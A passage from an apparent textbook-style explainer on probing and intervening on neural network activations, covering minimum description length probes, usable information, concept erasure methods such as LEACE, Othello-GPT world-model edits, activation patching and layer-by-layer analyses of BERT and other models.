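*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures the effort of learning the labels together with the final accuracy. As an illustration, Alice has the activation vectors and their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both had a trained probe, a label to which the probe assigns probability p would take −log₂ p bits to send, so good predictions would make the message short. But Bob doesn't have the probe,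 so a fair count must include the bits needed to get it to him.

The *online code* does this without sending any weights. Alice sends the first block of labels at full price. Both of them then train the same probe on that block, Alice uses it to encode the next block, they retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their vectors)

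where K is the number of possible labels, tᵢ is the number of labels sent after i blocks, and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples. The sum covers every block after the first.

Suppose 1,000 labels from two equally common classes are sent in blocks that end at labels 100, 500 and 1,000. The first block takes 100 bits. If the probe trained on it gives the correct labels a probability of 0.9, each later label takes 0.152 bits and the total is 237 bits. Now suppose that with a different layer the probe still gives each class a probability of 0.5 after 100 examples and reaches 0.9 only after 500. The second block then takes 400 bits and the total is 576. The final probes are equally accurate, but the concept is much easier to learn from the first layer.

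Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech comparison on ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags | Online code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbits | 302 kbits |
| First recurrent | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbits | 515 kbits |
| Second recurrent | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbits | 717 kbits |

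In the first recurrent layer, accuracy on the real tags and accuracy on the random tags differ by less than 6 points, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits to encode. On the word embeddings, accuracy is higher for the random tags, because they depend only on the word, while the real tags sometimes depend on context. Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings on this layer. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

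They also tried a code that transmits the probe's weights explicitly and removes neurons the probe doesn't need. For the first recurrent layer, this reduced the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, and to 272 and 260 for the random ones. This procedure automatically finds the kind of small probe that Hewitt and Liang had to find by hand.

Whether the first or second recurrent layer represents parts of speech better depends on the measure. The first is better by code length, and the second is better by selectivity. These results are compatible because the first layer makes real tags somewhat easier to learn and random tags much easier to learn.

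### Information that a given kind of probe can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, change the definition of information instead. They start with a set V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes, and define the remaining uncertainty as the lowest average loss that any member of V can reach:

H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)]

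The usable information about Y in X is then

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

where ∅ means that the predictor sees no input and has to rely on how common each label is. If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors of a number with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise, it is the share of variance explained, R², multiplied by the variance of Y.

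Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow through computation. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains all the information in the plain text but can't be used by someone without the key. Decrypting it creates usable information. The hidden layer of the XOR network also creates usable information, although it carries no more information about the answer than the raw inputs do. If V is the set of logistic regressions, the raw inputs contain 0 bits of usable information, because the best such probe predicts 50 per cent for all four inputs. The hidden layer contains 1 bit.

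This removes the paradox in the argument of Pimentel and colleagues. A trained layer can contain more usable information about syntax than the sentence or an untrained network, even if the mutual information is the same in all of them. But every claim now depends on V. "The layer encodes tense" becomes "linear probes can extract 0.8 bits about tense from this layer", and researchers have to justify choosing linear probes. A common justification is that later layers begin by taking weighted sums of the activations, so they have easy access to whatever a linear probe can find. But later layers also apply nonlinear functions, so they may use information that a linear probe misses.

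Usable information is defined by the best predictor in V, regardless of how many examples it takes to find it. Description length depends on that number too, so the two measures can disagree when labels are scarce. Usable information is practical to estimate for simple families of predictors. Xu and colleagues prove that for linear predictors of limited size, the estimation error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples.

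### Labels that go along with something else

None of these measures helps if the labels themselves are confounded. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) deliberately created such a confound by following the common practice of drawing each type of reasoning from a different benchmark. They took 250 questions each from LogiQA 2.0 for deductive reasoning, ARC-Challenge for inductive reasoning and αNLI for abductive reasoning (choosing the best explanation for some observations). They ran the questions through the language model Qwen3-14B and trained linear probes to predict the type of reasoning from the vector at the last input token. At layer 32 of 40, the probe was 100 per cent accurate on held-out questions.

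A probe could get the same perfect score by recognising the benchmark, because every deductive question came from LogiQA, every inductive one from ARC and every abductive one from αNLI. The score therefore does not show that the model has a separate internal state for each type of reasoning. The benchmarks are easy to tell apart, since αNLI questions have two answer options and the others have four, and ARC consists of science questions. When Sahoo and colleagues kept only the two benchmarks with four options, accuracy stayed near perfect, so the number of options was not the only cue.

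Random control labels would not have exposed the problem. A probe can't predict a random label for a question it has never seen, so selectivity would be high. The code length would be short, and the usable information would be close to the maximum of 1.58 bits for three equally common classes. The layer does encode the labels in an accessible form, but the labels may not mean what the researcher thinks.

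Sahoo and colleagues then tried to remove the format from the activations. They predicted each activation vector from the benchmark it came from, the number of options and the length of the model's response, subtracted the prediction and trained new probes on what was left. Accuracy fell to about 33.5 per cent, close to the 33.3 per cent expected by chance. They concluded that the separation was entirely due to format.

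The experiment does not support this conclusion. Subtracting what the benchmark predicts gives the three groups of vectors almost the same mean. When classes are equally common and have equal means, logistic regression does best with all its weights at zero, so it can only guess. Each type of reasoning corresponds to a single benchmark here, so the subtraction would also have erased a genuine representation of reasoning type. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they may have removed genuine signal. They leave to future work the more informative test of subtracting only what the number of options and the response length predict. Their experiment does show that the original 100 per cent accuracy was not evidence of separate types of reasoning, because the data could not distinguish them from separate benchmarks.

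The remedy is to collect data in which the concept and the confound don't always occur together. Marks and Tegmark added negated statements to separate truth from probable wording, and Sahoo and colleagues recommend benchmarks in which all three types of reasoning share the same format and vocabulary. Where such data don't exist, a researcher can train the probe on some benchmarks and test it on others with the same labels. A probe that only detects whether a question comes from LogiQA should do badly on deductive questions from other benchmarks.

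### Why a failed probe does not show that information is absent

The inequality used by Pimentel and colleagues gives only a lower bound on how much information the vectors contain about the label. A good probe therefore establishes a minimum, but when a probe does badly, the bound is near zero and the vectors could still contain any amount.

In principle, BERT's vectors identify the word, so they contain at least as much information about its part of speech as a fixed fastText vector for the same word. Yet Pimentel and colleagues' estimate of this information was lower for BERT in six of the eleven languages, with the largest gap, 0.13 bits, in Turkish. They attribute this to the limited training data, which left the probes on BERT further from the best possible predictions than the probes on fastText. If they had not known that BERT's vectors contain at least as much information, they could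 have taken the result as evidence that BERT had lost some.

Zhang and Bowman's untrained network shows the same thing with a single set of vectors. When they trained the probes on less data, the score went from good to bad, although the information in the vectors stayed the same.

A probe can also fail because it is too simple. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information but low usable information. Hewitt and Liang found a milder case when they trained probes to predict which word each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. A bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words with a single matrix, reached 89.0 per cent accuracy, and a probe with two hidden layers reached 93.9. They concluded that the bilinear probe could not extract some of the information about sentence structure,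 although the larger probe may also have learned more of the task itself.

A negative result therefore shows only that a particular probe failed at a particular layer and token, with a particular number of examples. It is stronger evidence that the concept is absent if more powerful probes also fail, and if the same probe succeeds on a comparable concept with the same amount of data. Proving absence requires an argument from the network's architecture. For example, if each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, the vector at a statement's first word can't encode whether the statement is true.

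## Testing whether the network uses what a probe finds

A layer can contain information that no later layer uses. Examples include the parts of speech in Zhang and Bowman's untrained network and the relative clauses that Elman's network needlessly kept apart. In a transformer's residual stream, information that layer 5 needed may still be present at layer 20, when it is no longer needed. A concept can also be decodable only because it correlates with another concept that the network needs.

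A network *uses* encoded information if changing that information changes the output in the matching way. For example, if a network uses a layer's encoding of a plural subject, changing that encoding to singular should change the predicted verb from "chase" to "chases". Such an edit is called an *intervention*. The researcher pauses the run at one layer, alters the activation vector, lets the remaining layers compute as usual, and compares the output with that of an unedited run. The three main kinds of edit erase a concept, add a direction, or swap a component between two inputs.

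### Erasing a direction

If a linear probe has the weight vector w, the simplest erasure is

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

This projects the activation vector onto the directions at right angles to w. Every edited vector has position zero along w, so the old probe does no better than chance. A newly trained probe may still succeed. In the earlier example with two correlated neurons (class means (1, 0) and (−1, 0), variances 1, correlation 0.8), the best linear probe computes h1 − 0.8·h2 and is right 95.2 per cent of the time.

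Erasing that probe's direction leaves only the position along the perpendicular direction, and this position is proportional to 0.8·h1 + h2. The class averages of this sum are 0.8 and −0.8. Its variance within a class is 0.64 + 1 + 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 2.92, so its standard deviation is 1.71. Each average is 0.47 standard deviations from the cut-off, so a new probe is right 68 per cent of the time. If the researcher instead erases the difference of means, (1, 0), only the uninformative h2 remains, and a new probe is right 50 per cent of the time.

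*LEACE* (2023) proves the general rule behind these two numbers. Linear probes trained with a convex loss, such as the one in logistic regression, can do no better than a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same mean activation vector. One direction of the proof follows from Jensen's inequality, which implies that a linear probe's average loss is at least what it would be if every activation vector were replaced by its class mean. If the means are equal, the probe would then give the same output for every example, which amounts to a constant guess. Erasing (1, 0) makes the two class means equal, but erasing (1, −0.8) does not.

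An older method, *iterated nullspace projection*, repeats the erasure until nothing is left to find:

1. Train a linear probe for the concept.
2. Project all activation vectors onto the directions that the probe ignores. For a probe with several classes and weight matrix W, the projection is P = I − W⁺W, where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse, so that WP = 0.
3. Train a new probe on the projected vectors and repeat until it does no better than always guessing the most common class.

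In the two-neuron example, the first round leaves 68 per cent. The second round removes the only remaining direction, so every input ends up at the same point. This erases the concept, but it also erases all of h2, which carried no information about the concept.

The method introduced in *LEACE*, least-squares concept erasure, makes the class means equal with the smallest possible average change to the vectors:

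r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the overall mean, W rescales the space so that the activations vary equally in all directions, and P projects onto the part of the rescaled space that covaries with the labels. For a concept with two classes, this reduces to

r(h) = h − [w·(h − μ) / w·δ] δ, with w = Σ_h⁻¹δ

where δ is the difference of class means and Σ_h is the covariance of all the activation vectors. The formula reads the concept with the best linear probe and subtracts the result along the difference of means. It changes (h1, h2) in the example to (0.8·h2, h2), which keeps the part of h1 that h2 predicts.

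| Erasure | What remains | New linear probe | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe's direction | 0.8·h1 + h2 | 68% | 0.83 |
| Difference of means | h2 | 50% | 2.00 |
| LEACE | h2, with a copy of 0.8·h2 in the first neuron | 50% | 1.36 |
| Iterated projection, two rounds | nothing | 50% | 3.00 |

Giving both classes the same mean blocks only certain probes. In XOR, for example, the raw inputs with answer 1 and those with answer 0 both have the mean (0.5, 0.5), so LEACE would leave them unchanged, and a network with a hidden layer would still compute the answer. Even a linear score can remain informative, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out for AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose all negative examples are at 0 along some direction, while three quarters of the positive ones are at 1 and the rest at −3.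 Both means are 0, so logistic regression finds nothing, but the AUROC is 0.75.

### What BERT loses when a concept is erased

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used erasure to test which linguistic properties BERT needs to predict words. They ran iterated projection on the vectors in its last layer, passed the projected vectors to the step that scores the vocabulary, and counted how often BERT still predicted the correct word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any erasure, BERT's accuracy was about 94 per cent.

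| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random directions | Word accuracy, property erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
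| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

A linear probe detects the starts of phrases with 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 59 per cent for always guessing the more common answer. Yet erasing this information doesn't hurt word prediction at all. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how much erasing the property hurt word prediction, although six is a small sample for estimating a correlation.

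The evidence that BERT uses parts of speech is stronger than the accuracies alone suggest, because the errors are what we would expect from losing that information. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words from BERT and erased the 12 part-of-speech tags, accuracy fell from 82 to 17 per cent on determiners such as "the", but only from 43 to 34 per cent on nouns. Determiners are a small class, so knowing the part of speech leaves few candidates, while a noun could be any of thousands of words. In the sentences they inspected, "and", "of" and "a" turned into "rotate", "say" and "final". The evidence for grammatical relations is weak, because erasing them removes 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, and removing that many at random is enough to destroy most predictions.

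The result for phrases has two qualifications. First, BERT's input in the table's experiments included the word it had to predict, which makes the task close to copying. When that word was hidden, erasing phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 per cent, while erasing random directions lowered it to 57.3, so BERT does appear to use phrase boundaries slightly. Second, erasure at the last layer tests only what happens after that layer. When Elazar and colleagues erased the boundaries in the middle layers, word prediction worsened more, so BERT may already have used this information before the last layer.

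They also tested whether the erasure removed more than the property. They attached the correct label to each erased vector and retrained the last step. This restored accuracy for most properties, but accuracy for grammatical relations recovered only to 74 per cent, so that erasure had removed other information as well. The test somewhat overstates the recovery, because the retraining and the extra label raise accuracy by 3 to 4 points even without erasure.

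Random directions are also a weak control because they often carry less of the vectors' variation than concept directions do, so removing them changes the vectors less. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, added a control using directions chosen to remove the same amount of variation as the direction being tested. They took models trained on both images and text, computed the difference between the average text vector and the average image vector, and erased that direction while the models solved problems posed in words. In the model Chameleon-7B, accuracy on following navigation instructions fell by 27.6 points, while accuracy on logical expressions rose by 5.6. Neither the matched directions nor any of 101 random directions had a comparable effect.

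### Adding a direction

Instead of removing a concept, a researcher can push the activation vector towards a different value of it:

h′ = h + α·d

where d is a direction and α sets the size of the push. The output should then change in a predictable way, which is a more demanding test than whether performance falls. Almost any damage to a vector can lower accuracy, but few edits would turn one specific answer into another.

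The effect depends on the next layer's weights. A neuron that computes r·h changes by α(r·d), so the edit does nothing to it if r and d are at right angles. In the two-neuron example, suppose the next layer computes 0.8·h1 + h2. This sum alone predicts the class 68 per cent of the time. But moving the vector along the best probe's direction, (1, −0.8), leaves the sum unchanged, because 0.8 × 1 − 1 × 0.8 = 0. Moving it along the difference of means changes the sum. So even if an edit along an accurate probe's direction has no effect, the network may still use the concept through a different combination of neurons.

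### Othello-GPT

The best-known test of this kind uses the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A game can be written as a list of the squares played, without showing the board. To know which moves are legal, one has to work out the position from the list.

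Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on such lists. The network, Othello-GPT, has 8 layers and vectors of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four occupied at the start. The researchers did not give it the rules or specify which squares are neighbours. They trained one version on four fifths of a set of about 140,000 championship games, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves.

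After training on the random games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. The version trained on championship games made illegal predictions 5.17 per cent of the time. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another version only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves. It predicted illegal moves 0.02 per cent of the time on games that began with the fourth.

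Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The error of linear probes never fell below 20 per cent, not much better than the roughly 27 per cent they had on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer reached an error of 1.7 per cent at layer 7. On the untrained network their error stayed above 25 per cent, so the probe's hidden layer wasn't simply computing the board by itself. The researchers concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

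To test whether the network uses this representation, they edited it. They chose a square, such as one with a white disc, and adjusted the activation vector by gradient descent until the probe reported a black one:

x′ = x − α · ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here p is the probe, B′ is the desired board and L is the probe's loss. They applied the edit at the latest move, starting at layer 4 and repeating it at every later layer. If the desired board had N legal moves, they compared these with the network's top N predictions and counted both the legal moves that were missing and the illegal moves that were included. Judged against the desired board, the predictions had an average of 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it.

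A second set of 1,000 tests used boards that no legal game can produce. Errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network cannot have memorised the legal moves for these boards, because it had never seen a game that led to one. This is strong evidence that the network computes its predictions from the encoded position. The same edits show which squares matter for a prediction. For the network trained on random games, these were almost exactly the squares whose discs made the predicted move legal. For the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as expected if it had learned some strategy.

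In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that a linear probe is enough to recover the board state if the squares are labelled differently. They labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move. On the same network, linear probes for black and white never exceeded 75 per cent accuracy, while those for "mine" and "yours" reached 90.9 per cent at the first layer tested, 99.0 at layer 4 and 99.6 at layer 6. (They number the layers from 0, and Li and colleagues from 1.) *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly the same figures, from 90.8 to 99.5 per cent.

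The relative labels suit the task because the rules are the same for both players, so whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the mover, not on their colour. A disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is to move, or "yours" and White is to move. "Black" is therefore the exclusive or of "mine" and "White to move", which a linear probe can't compute from separate directions for the two. This is why the first probes failed, though they could still recognise empty squares. About 53 per cent of the squares are empty, so a probe that identified all of them and guessed the colour of the rest at random would be right about 76 per cent of the time, close to what the linear probes achieved.

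This finding made the edits much simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the vector at each layer. Changing the owner of a disc this way reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about the same as the 0.12 from the gradient method. Removing a disc reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02. They also found a direction for discs that the latest move had flipped, and subtracting it reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49.

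In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the decoding results to other models. They trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral, on Othello and report up to 99 per cent accuracy in recovering the board without supervision. The models also learned similar board features.

### Swapping a component between two inputs

Adding a direction requires choosing α, and a large α can produce a vector that no real input would produce. *Activation patching* instead takes the new vector from a second run. The researcher runs the network on a base input and a source input, and replaces an activation vector in the base run with the one from the source run. If the base is "The city of Paris is in France" and the source is "The city of Paris is in Spain", the researcher can patch the vector for one token at one layer and see whether the output changes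 as if the first statement were false. Marks and Tegmark used this method to find which tokens to probe for truth.

Patching the whole vector transfers everything it encodes. To test a single direction v, the researcher swaps only the position along it:

h′ = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v

Everything at right angles to v stays the same. The concept's value in the source input says what the output should become.

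The direction can come from a probe, but *distributed alignment search* learns it from the outcomes of swaps. It starts with a random direction v, swaps the component along v between many pairs of inputs, and measures how far the outputs are from what the source's concept values imply. It then adjusts v by gradient descent to reduce the difference, keeping the network's weights fixed. If the concept needs several dimensions, the search learns a rotation of the whole space and swaps several of the rotated coordinates. The search can find a different direction from a probe because it looks for one that changes the output rather than one that predicts the concept.

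### Birth years in Llama-2

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, compared the two approaches on the language model Llama-2-7B. They gave it 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" and looked at its probabilities for the next digit, which gives the decade. They took the activation vector at the last token of the name in layer 8 and fitted three directions to it, one each by unregularised least squares, ridge regression and alignment search. They tested each direction by swapping the vector's component along it between two people. After a swap, the model should predict the decade of the second person's birth.

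| Direction | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle to alignment search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
| Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| Alignment search | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

The probe loss is the mean squared error for birth years scaled to variance 1, and the intervention loss is the mean squared error of the predicted decade after a swap. The least-squares probe had by far the lowest probe loss, but swapping along its direction gave an intervention loss of 13.7, the same as leaving the vector alone.

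Emneby and colleagues explain this with a formula for the weight that a probe gives to each principal component of the activations:

weight = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

Here cov is the covariance between the component and the target in the sample, σ² is the component's variance, n is the number of examples and λ is the ridge penalty, which is 0 for least squares. A component unrelated to the birth year still has a small covariance with it by chance, typically σ/√n if the target has variance 1. Least squares divides this by σ², which gives a weight of about 1/(σ√n), so components that vary less get larger meaningless weights.

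For example, a component might have a standard deviation of 0.01 and no real relation to the birth year. With 8,000 examples, its covariance with the birth year would be around 0.0001 by chance. Least squares divides this by the component's variance, which gives a weight of about 1.1. A component with a standard deviation of 2 and a real correlation of 0.5 gets a weight of only 0.25. With thousands of components that hardly vary, the direction a least-squares probe finds is therefore mostly noise. A penalty of 10,000 adds 1.25 to the variance in each division, which reduces the first weight to about 0.0001 and the second only to 0.19.

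The data fit this account. Of the 4,096 components, 3,976 had a covariance with birth year within three standard errors of zero. Emneby and colleagues also ran alignment search on only the 100 components with the largest least-squares weights, in case a combination of them had an effect that the single components lacked, and found no direction that changed the output. Ridge regression gave little weight to the top component, whose variance was over 25,000, so it doesn't simply favor the components that vary most.

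The probe losses in the table come from the data used to fit the probes. When Emneby and colleagues held out a fifth of the examples, the least-squares loss rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the ridge loss rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. A test set would have been enough to show that the least-squares probe was bad, without any intervention. But a test set doesn't always reveal this. In a small transformer that tracks the hidden state of a random process, their least-squares probe also predicted best on held-out data, yet swaps along its direction still had almost no effect.

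The other two directions succeed only partly. If the source decades were spread evenly over the century, an edit that always moved the prediction to the middle would have a loss of 8.25, not much worse than the 7.1 for ridge. Alignment search was trained to minimise the intervention loss, so its low loss is expected. The agreement between the two methods is more interesting, because the ridge directions were fitted without interventions, which were used only to choose λ from about a dozen values. The chosen direction is still within 27 degrees of the one from alignment search, whereas two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart. The experiment covers one language model and one numerical concept, and the theory doesn't cover logistic regression.

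### How interventions can mislead

An ideal edit would change every trace of the concept and nothing else. These two requirements, which Elazar and colleagues call completeness and selectivity, conflict because erasing one direction may leave a copy of the concept elsewhere, while erasing hundreds also removes whatever else those directions encode. If performance then falls, the researcher doesn't know whether the cause was losing the concept or losing the other information.

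Zhang and colleagues studied two models, BAGEL and Janus-Pro, that have separate pathways for understanding and generating images. Probes could decode spatial information from the understanding pathway, but erasing its text-image direction damaged all kinds of tasks. None of the larger sets of directions they tried affected spatial tasks selectively either. They concluded that the models don't rely on this encoding for spatial reasoning in the way they rely on the generation pathway. But the text-image direction overlapped with the main components of the activations, so erasing it was too broad an edit to test whether the models use the spatial information. They may use it, mixed with other information they need.

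An edit can also fail because later layers restore the concept. After Elazar and colleagues erased the 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, new probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. The later layers may have rebuilt the tags from nonlinear traces or from the surrounding words. In Othello-GPT, the next layer tended to undo an edit to a disc, so Li and colleagues repeated the edit at every layer. Nanda and colleagues likewise had to edit several layers before the predictions changed. They suggest that later layers still read older information in the residual stream, or that the network repairs itself after damage, as other researchers have observed in language models.

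A network may also have more than one way to reach an answer. From about the middle of an Othello game, the network often gets all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it gets the complete board right. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it uses a shortcut, since most empty squares are legal moves late in the game. Yet editing the board representation still worked in the second half of the game, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the representation affects the output even though the network may not need it. An edit with no effect is weak evidence that a concept is unused, because another pathway may be compensating.

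The opposite error occurs when an edit changes the output even though the network doesn't normally use the edited direction. An artificial vector can activate a pathway that is inactive on real inputs. Swaps reduce this risk because each component takes a value that some real input produced, but the combination may still be one that no real input produces.

Alignment search can also succeed by constructing the concept itself instead of finding it in the network. A single direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions has 4,095 free parameters, so the search can overfit, and researchers should test the result on new pairs of inputs. The risk is greater if the search can use any invertible map instead of a rotation. Such a map can assign each activation vector two coordinates, one for the concept and one for everything else, so that after a swap the inverse map returns another activation vector that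 happens to produce the desired answer. With enough freedom, this works even for a network with random weights, which has never learned the concept. Researchers can check for this by running the same search on an untrained network. If it succeeds there too, its success on the trained network is weak evidence of what that network computes.

### Probes as a source of hypotheses

Because of these problems, many researchers use probes to generate hypotheses and interventions to test them. Elazar and colleagues describe using a probe to find out whether a concept is decodable, then erasing the concept to test whether the network uses it. This approach is practical because, once the activations are stored, fitting a probe for another concept takes seconds, while every edit requires a new run of the network.

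Li and colleagues used probes to choose what to edit in Othello-GPT, and the edits confirmed that the network used what the probes had found. The main difficulty with this approach is choosing the right labels. The first hypothesis used the labels black and white, which are natural to someone looking at a board, and the data alone didn't suggest the better ones. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites the case as evidence that whether a representation counts as linear depends on how the researcher defines the concept.

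## What changes from layer to layer

Alain and Bengio fitted a linear probe at every stage of ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Each of its 16 blocks adds a correction to its input, much as a transformer layer adds to the residual stream. A probe on the raw pixels misclassified 99 per cent of the validation images. The error then fell at every block but one, where it rose by one percentage point.

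| Blocks | Channels | Probe error, first block | Probe error, last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 256 | 94% | 88% |
| 4–7 | 512 | 87% | 76% |
| 8–13 | 1,024 | 77% | 51% |
| 14–16 | 2,048 | 41% | 31% |

Each probe received one number per channel, and the number of channels grows with depth, so later probes had more numbers to work with. But the error also falls within groups of blocks, where the number of channels is constant. It falls by 26 points in the third group, and 53 points of the 63-point drop between the first block and the last occur within groups. Probes of Inception v3, another image classifier, showed a similarly smooth improvement with depth after about two weeks of training.

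The last step of both networks is a linear classifier, and training corrects the network whenever that classifier gets an image wrong. The vectors it receives therefore have to be linearly separable by class. Raw pixels are not, so separability has to increase somewhere between the input and the last step. The training objective doesn't require the increase to be steady, and Alain and Bengio were surprised that it was. Additive blocks may contribute to this steadiness, since a modest correction can't rearrange the whole space at once, but Inception v3 has no such blocks.

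Some of the improvement doesn't need training. In a small network for handwritten digits with random weights, the probe error fell from 8 to 2 per cent, mostly at the first ReLU. Extra depth also doesn't always help. Alain and Bengio built a 128-layer network with a connection that bypassed the first half. The network learned its task, but the probes showed that no useful signal passed through the bypassed layers.

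Researchers usually probe language models for something other than their training task, such as grammar or topic, so the last layer isn't necessarily the best one to probe.

### The order of linguistic tasks in BERT

Older language software first tagged parts of speech, then parsed the sentence, and only then determined who did what to whom (semantic roles) and which expressions refer to the same thing (coreference). *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) tested whether BERT's layers follow the same order.

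Separate probes at each layer can't settle this, because the information for one label may be spread over several layers. Tenney and colleagues instead trained a series of cumulative probes. The first received only the word embeddings, the second received the embeddings and layer 1, and so on, with each probe learning its own weighted average of the available layers. The gain from layer ℓ is

Δ(ℓ) = Score(ℓ) − Score(ℓ − 1)

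and the *expected layer* of a task is the average layer weighted by these gains:

E = Σ ℓ·Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)

For example, if the scores are 80 with the embeddings alone and 86, 89 and 90 with one, two and three layers added, the gains are 6, 3 and 1. The expected layer is (1×6 + 2×3 + 3×1)/10 = 1.5. The 80 points from the embeddings do not count, so the measure describes only the examples that need context.

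The second measure, the *centre of gravity*, is the average layer number, with each layer weighted by how much it contributes to a probe that has access to all layers. By both measures, parts of speech came first, followed by constituents (phrases), grammatical dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT gave the same general order, with each task at roughly the same relative depth.

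The two measures give different absolute depths, however. In the 24-layer model, the gains were largest in layers 1 to 7 for many tasks, while the probes put most of their weight on layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues suggest that shallow cues are enough to resolve easy examples in the early layers, and only hard ones need the later layers. The order is also an average over sentences. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the semantic role came before the entity type. The probes first labelled Toronto as a place. After identifying it as the thing being smoked, they changed the label to an organisation, which is correct for a sports team.

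In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) reproduced the results but disputed the interpretation. Coreference often connects words that are far apart, while a named entity usually covers a few adjacent words. If BERT needs more layers to combine distant words, coreference will have a later expected layer even if it is no more abstract. They therefore grouped the test examples by *context length*, the distance between the first and last words involved.

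Within every range of context lengths, the expected layer was lower for dependencies than for named entities. But if all the dependencies in a dataset span at least nine words and all the entities span three to five, the order reverses. By varying the mix of lengths for seven tasks, Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 of the 5,040 possible orders, which still rules out about 96 per cent of them. The result undermines claims about the exact order of tasks but is consistent with tasks differing in depth.

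*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) reports roughly the same order in a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one, though the most informative layers come earlier in the multilingual model. A closer look at part-of-speech tagging showed that the order is less clear than it first appears.

Researchers can also locate a property by erasing it and measuring how much the model's predictions suffer. When Elazar and colleagues erased the 12 part-of-speech tags from one layer at a time, word prediction suffered most at layer 11 of 12, even though probes could decode the tags from every layer with more than 80 per cent accuracy. When they hid the word to be predicted, erasing the tags harmed prediction most around layers 3 and 12. The layer where a property becomes decodable can therefore be far from the layer where erasing it harms prediction most.

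### Middle layers compared with the last

Search engines and similar applications represent a text as a single vector, called a text embedding, usually taken from a model's last layer. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested embeddings from every layer on 32 tasks from a standard benchmark: ten in classification, nine in rating how similar two sentences are, six in clustering, four in ranking search results and three in detecting matching pairs.

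The models had different designs. Pythia and Llama 3 are transformers that predict the next token. BERT fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. LLM2Vec models are language models trained further to produce text embeddings. Mamba predicts the next token but replaces attention with a running state like that of a recurrent network. For all of these designs, some intermediate layer performed better than the last one on nearly every task. The average improvement ranged from 2 to 16 per cent, and the best layer was often near the middle of the network.

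*Does Representation Matter?* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by the same group, gives the scores for three models.

| Model | Last layer, average score | Best layer, average score | Tasks where the last layer was not best |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM2Vec, 8 billion parameters | 64.7% | 66.8% | 100% |
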